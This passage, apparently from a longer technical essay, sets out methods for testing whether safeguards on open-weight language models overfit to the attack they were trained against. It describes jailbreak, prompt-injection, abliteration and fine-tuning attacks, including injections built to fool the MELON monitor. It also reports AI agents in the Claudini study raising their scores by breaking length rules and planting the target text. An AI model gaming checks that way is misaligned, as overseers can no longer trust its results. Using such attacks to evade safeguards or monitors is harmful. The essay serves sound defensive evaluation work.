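Overfitting is a difference between results, so a tester has to compare how a defense does against the simulated attacker with how it does against other attackers in the same threat model. A single attack can't reveal overfitting, however strong it is. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

| Step | What it can catch |
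|---|---|
| 1. State the threat model | A claim that no experiment could contradict |
| 2. Reproduce the simulated attack | A defense that is weak even against its own attacker, or a faulty attack |
| 3. Repeat it with other seeds | Protection that depends on luck |
| 4. Change one setting at a time | The particular setting on which the protection depends |
| 5. Vary the settings together | Combinations that succeed where no single change does |
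| 6. Hold out a whole class of attack | Protection that stops at one method |
| 7. Build an attack from the defense's mechanism | Protection that fails once the attacker knows how it works |
| 8. Have outsiders repeat the work | The designers' own mistakes and blind spots |

Most of this advice comes from research on adversarial examples.

### The claim and the first attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask developers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without these, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to disprove. For a model that has unlearned hazardous biology, the attacker's goal might be to raise accuracy on the hazardous questions above 60% while losing no more than a tenth of the model's general ability. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows everything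 about how the defense works. The attacker might be allowed 500 steps of any kind of fine-tuning, with up to 50 attempts.

The limits assumed for the attacker also have to be believable. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many real attackers could run 100 steps of an attack on a classifier but not 1,000. Once the developer has stated the limits, they apply to the tester too, so an attack that exceeds them doesn't refute the developer's claim, though it may be worth knowing about.

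The tester then runs the simulated attack, exactly as the defender ran it in training, on the defended model and on a control, which is the same model trained without the inner loop. For TAR, the control would be the model with only the ordinary safeguard from the first step of its training. If the attack breaks the defended model as easily as the control, the defense is weak and there is no robustness to overfit. If the attack fails even on the control, something is probably wrong with the attack. Carlini and colleagues also recommend removing the attacker's budget limit, since an attack that still fails is faulty.

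### Repeating the attack

Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of seeds. A tester who runs it once will probably report that the defense held, but by the formula given earlier, an attacker with five attempts has an 83% chance of breaking it.

Five failed attacks in a row rule out only success rates above about 45% at the usual 95% confidence, because an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail all five runs about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 failures in a row. A rate that low still matters, because an attacker who makes 50 attempts at a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Five runs were enough to expose TAR's weakness only because attacks on it often succeeded.

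Few testers can run every attack on a large model 59 times, but they can at least report the number of runs and the best result as well as the mean.

### Changing the settings

The next step is to change the learning rate, warm-up, batch size, optimizer, dataset, number of steps and which weights are trained, one at a time. The fine-tuning software should change too, since it made a difference for both TAR and RepNoise. Changing one thing at a time shows what the protection depends on. Qi and colleagues changed TAR's warm-up and decay together, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

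A useful first test, suggested by Carlini and colleagues, is to double the number of attack steps and check whether the attack does better. If it does, the shorter attack had not had its full effect. They also point out that an attacker with a larger budget should never do worse, so a success rate that falls as the budget grows is a sign of a badly tuned attack.

Changing one attack setting at a time can miss a weakness that appears only when several settings change together. In the one-weight example with a curvature of 25, suppose the simulated attack runs for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and the threat model allows 100 steps. If only the number of steps is raised to 100, the attack fails because the weight diverges. If only the learning rate is lowered, to 0.002, the attack fails because the weight has fallen only to 0.60 after ten steps. With both changes, the weight drops below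 the success threshold of 0.1 at step 45.

Searching over the settings jointly, as *TamperBench* does with 40 trials per attack, can find combinations like this. But the search can also overfit. When *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated research on attacks, tuned 25 published prompt attacks with 100 trials each, the results kept improving on the tuning examples but stalled on new ones. A tester should therefore choose the settings on one set of questions and report the result on another.

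### Holding out a class of attack

Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest known. It may no longer be the strongest against a model trained to resist it. They add that running many nearly identical attacks is of little use. A better test is to set aside a whole class of attacks, such as every LoRA attack or every attack other than fine-tuning, until the defense is finished. If the developer uses the results to improve the defense, that class is no longer held out, and the next version needs to be tested against a different one.

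*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* runs this kind of test, using abliteration and prefilling against defenses trained to resist fine-tuning. It also argues that attackers are likely to try these methods before fine-tuning because they take fewer resources. That is a good reason to test them even when a developer claims protection only against fine-tuning.

Testing a defense would be easier if a few attacks could stand in for the rest. To see whether they could, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* ran eleven attacks on 65 versions of one Llama model, each trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in the attacks' success. The results of harmful fine-tuning differed from those of the other attacks, so a test without it would miss a lot.

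However, the analysis weighted each model by how well it had unlearned the material while staying useful. The best TAR model scored 0.09 on this measure, compared with 0.96 for the best model overall. TAR therefore had almost no influence on the result, so we can't assume that the same few patterns describe defenses trained against simulated fine-tuning.

The study also held out one attack more strictly, by keeping it secret. Co-authors at the UK government's AI Security Institute used a proprietary prompt attack that the other researchers couldn't see. On 60 of the 65 models, the better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the secret attack. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, but it recovered less on the other five models, so it can't replace testing such prompts.

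In the same study, TAR resisted eight of nine fine-tuning attacks. None of these attacks lasted more than 16 steps, whereas TAR's designers had simulated attacks of 64 steps. A test shorter than the simulation can show that a defense works against brief attacks, but not whether it works against attacks longer than the simulated ones.

### Attacking the mechanism

An *adaptive attack* is designed to get around a defense, based on an account of why the defense works. For example, Qi and colleagues used a gentler warm-up against TAR, which was not technically new but was based on a guess about how TAR worked.

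Developers often call a test adaptive when it isn't tailored to the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses against adversarial examples, all from leading conferences, and got around every one. Nearly all had come with adaptive tests, but a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those the designers had tried. Several designers had also combined their method with adversarial training and ended up with less robustness than adversarial training gives alone. Tramèr and colleagues blame weak attacks in the training loop, since a model trained on an attack that often fails won't resist a stronger one.

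The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is reading for someone else. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. One of the defenses, Meta-SecAlign, is a model trained on examples of injected instructions. A standard collection of attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while a search that adapted to the model's behavior succeeded 96% of the time.

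Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. In their view, adversarial training has produced real robustness only when it optimizes the attack inside the training loop (bilevel training), and even then the robustness extends only to the kinds of attack the loop searches.

Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defenses, illustrates both. Its designers trained this detector with a min-max objective, which makes it a bilevel defense. They reported that it caught almost all attacks, including some found by a gradient-based search. Nasr and colleagues then trained another language model to write injections, rewarding it for those that worked. Its injections got past the detector every time and made the target model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The difference looks like overfitting, although the two sets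 of attacks may have differed in strength as well as in kind.

Another case gives a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defense works. MELON runs a model twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as coming from hidden instructions. An attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this method. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search found injections that told the model to ignore them if it was only writing a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

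### Bringing in other people

A defense's designers are well placed to find its weak points, but after months of trying to make it work, they may stop looking too soon. Carlini and colleagues therefore want outsiders to repeat even careful evaluations. They estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one re-examined existing defenses.

Developers can make a defense easier to test by releasing the code and the exact model they tested. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined defenses for image classifiers, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. For defenses against prompt injection, letting people try attacks by hand also helps. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every task.

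Outside tests of tamper resistance have usually given lower figures than the designers' own. But the comparison by Casper and colleagues mentioned earlier gives the two sets of figures in different units. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while independent testers find that it lasts several hundred steps. *TamperBench* repeats the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. A step usually processes a batch of examples, so with batches of 64, an attack with 10,000 examples takes about 156 steps. A developer's claim about examples and a tester's finding about steps could therefore both be true.

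There is still good evidence of a gap when both sides use the same unit. TAR's designers reduced their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds after outsiders tested it. For most large open-weight models, the public can't make even this comparison. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

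### Using AI agents to search for attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defense needs its own careful treatment. *Claudini* is evidence that AI agents can now do part of this work. The researchers gave agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published attacks, their results, and a program that scored new attacks under a fixed computing budget. All the attacks search for a short string of tokens that forces the model to give a particular output when added to a prompt. The agent wrote a new attack, tested it, studied the result and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds.

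In one experiment, an agent used a single harmful request to develop attacks on a model that OpenAI released for detecting unsafe requests. On 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction, its best attack got past the detector 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published attack. In another experiment, agents developed attacks on three ordinary models, and the researchers then tried those attacks on the largest version of Meta-SecAlign. The best one succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best published attack, even after an automatic search for the published attack's best settings.

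Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing ideas. *Claudini* treats the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do and argues that every new defense should be tested with this kind of search. But the agents were improving general-purpose attacks, not working out how a particular defense works, so the search can't yet fully replace an adaptive attack. In an earlier benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, agents tried to break specific defenses for image classifiers. According to *Claudini*, the best agents broke 75% of the defenses written as exercises but only 21% of those from real research.

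Agents can also raise their scores without finding a better attack. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and trying many random seeds. The reported score improved a lot, but the attack worked no better on new examples. GPT-5.5 found it could put the target text in the starting prompt. A tester who uses agents needs to check the winning attack on held-out examples and have someone read it.

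The ban on searching over seeds made sense in *Claudini*, which was looking for attacks that work on many targets, but someone attacking one downloaded model has no reason to follow it. The same kind of agent loop could vary the data, schedule and trained weights of a fine-tuning attack, and retry as often as the threat model allows. *Claudini* tested only prompt attacks, so it is still unknown how much agents would add to existing tests of tamper resistance.

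### Measuring the gap

The results of these tests can be summarized in one number. Let $R(A)$ be the robustness of the defended model under attack $A$. For unlearning, this could be the original model's accuracy on the hazardous questions minus the attacked model's accuracy. Let $A_0$ be the simulated attack and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of deviations tested within the threat model, all with the same budget as $A_0$. The gap is

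$$\text{gap}=R(A_0)-\min_{A\in\mathcal{D}}R(A).$$

The original model's accuracy cancels out under this definition of robustness, so the gap is the attacked model's score after the worst deviation minus its score after the simulated attack.

The same budget means the same amount of computing, or whatever else the threat model limits, and the same number of attempts. Otherwise luck will widen the gap. Suppose a tester runs 50 equally strong attacks, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. To correct for this, the tester can rerun the highest-scoring attack with new seeds and use only the new results.

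The gap means little without the control model beside it. These invented figures give accuracy on the hazardous questions.

| | After simulated attack | After worst deviation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, trained without the inner loop | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Defense A | 25% | 63% | 38 points |
| Defense B | 58% | 64% | 6 points |
| Defense C | 27% | 32% | 5 points |
| Defense D | 25% | 45% | 20 points |

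Defense A has overfitted, because it stops the simulated attack completely but gives almost no protection against the worst deviation. B and C have nearly the same gap, but B is weak against every attack, whereas C protects well. A small gap therefore indicates a good defense only if the defended model also does much better than the control. D has partly overfitted, but it still holds accuracy 20 points below the control's in the worst case, so it may be worth using. If a defended model scored above the control after the worst deviation, the defense would have made that attack easier.

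Running both attacks on a model without the defense shows how much of the defended model's gap comes from the new attack being stronger in general. In the abliteration tests described earlier, harmful requests to the TAR model succeeded 50% of the time after fine-tuning and 83% after abliteration, a gap of about 33 points. For the model with no added defense, the rate rose from 77% to 99%, a gap of about 22 points. Roughly two-thirds of TAR's gap may therefore reflect the strength of abliteration rather than overfitting. The comparison is rough because the study did not match the attacks' budgets, and because the rate for the model with no added defense had little room to rise before reaching 100%.

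A measured gap is a lower bound, since a better search might find a worse deviation. A large gap is therefore strong evidence of overfitting, but a small gap is weak evidence against it unless the search was thorough. The attacked models must also keep most of their general ability, or the tester may mistake a broken model for a robust one.

### Why an average can hide a failure

Suppose a developer tries 28 attacks on a model. After 26 of them, accuracy on the hazardous questions is 25%, the level of random guessing. The other two restore it to 65%. The average is

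$$\frac{26\times 25\%+2\times 65\%}{28}\approx 27.9\%,$$

which looks like nearly complete protection. But an attacker who tries all 28 will keep a model that scores 65%.

The average also depends on how many similar attacks the developer includes. Adding 20 more variations that fail would lower it to 26.7% without making the model any safer. If the 26 failures were all versions of one method and the two successes were versions of another, averaging within each method and then across the two would give 45%. The worst case is 65% no matter how the developer groups the attacks.

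Qi and colleagues objected to the use of an average in TAR's original results. The main table averaged results over 28 attacks, 20 of which trained on the same biology collection and differed mainly in their settings. The two LoRA attacks, which largely broke the safeguard, counted for only one-fourteenth of the average. Qi and colleagues accept that average performance can be useful, but say that it should account for such clusters of similar attacks and that a security claim should emphasize the worst case.

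Carlini and colleagues go further and take the worst attack separately for each test example. If $f(a(x))$ is 1 when the defense holds on example $x$ under attack $a$ and 0 when it fails, they recommend reporting

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a} f(a(x))\quad\text{rather than}\quad \min_{a}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x)).$$

Suppose one attack makes a model answer half of a set of harmful requests and another makes it answer the other half. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but someone who keeps both attacked models can get an answer to every request. A combined success rate, which counts a request as answered if any attacked model answers it, suits tests of refusal. It would be misleading for multiple-choice tests of knowledge, because if 28 models guessed independently among four answers, at least one would almost always be right, and the attacker wouldn't know which.

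### The case for averages and costs

An average is sometimes a more useful measure than the worst case. Many people who fine-tune an open-weight model do not want to remove its safeguards but may do so by accident. To estimate how often this will happen, a developer needs an average weighted by the data and settings that people commonly use. Qi and colleagues agree that protection against harmless changes would be real progress, as long as the developer does not claim broader protection.

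*TamperBench* reports the average over malicious attacks alongside the worst case to indicate how much searching an attacker might need to do. If one setting in a hundred breaks a defense, an attacker who doesn't know which settings to try will take longer to find one that works than if half of them do.

A stronger argument for measuring cost is that, according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. With no limit on the attacker's budget, every defense has the same worst case, so we can't use the worst case to compare defenses. But a defense can make the attack more expensive. If one run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and the attacker can recognize a success, the expected cost is $c/p$. Suppose an attack on an undefended model costs $10 and always works. If a defense makes each run take five times as long, raising its cost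 to $50, and succeed only 30% of the time, the expected cost rises to about $167.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately don't count the resources an attack requires. They want to know whether a defense works at all, and they don't consider it secure if a few days of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. Their position is still close to that of researchers who do count resources, because both treat a small increase in the resources required as inadequate against a serious attacker. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They list several ways to measure the attacker's burden, including tokens, steps, computing and human effort, but researchers have not agreed on one. Computing may be the easiest to compare, but for some attackers the hard part could be finding suitable data or knowing which settings to try.

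For open-weight models, a typical attacker may also need much less effort than a test suggests. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Once one person has found a successful attack and shared the unprotected model, everyone else can download it.
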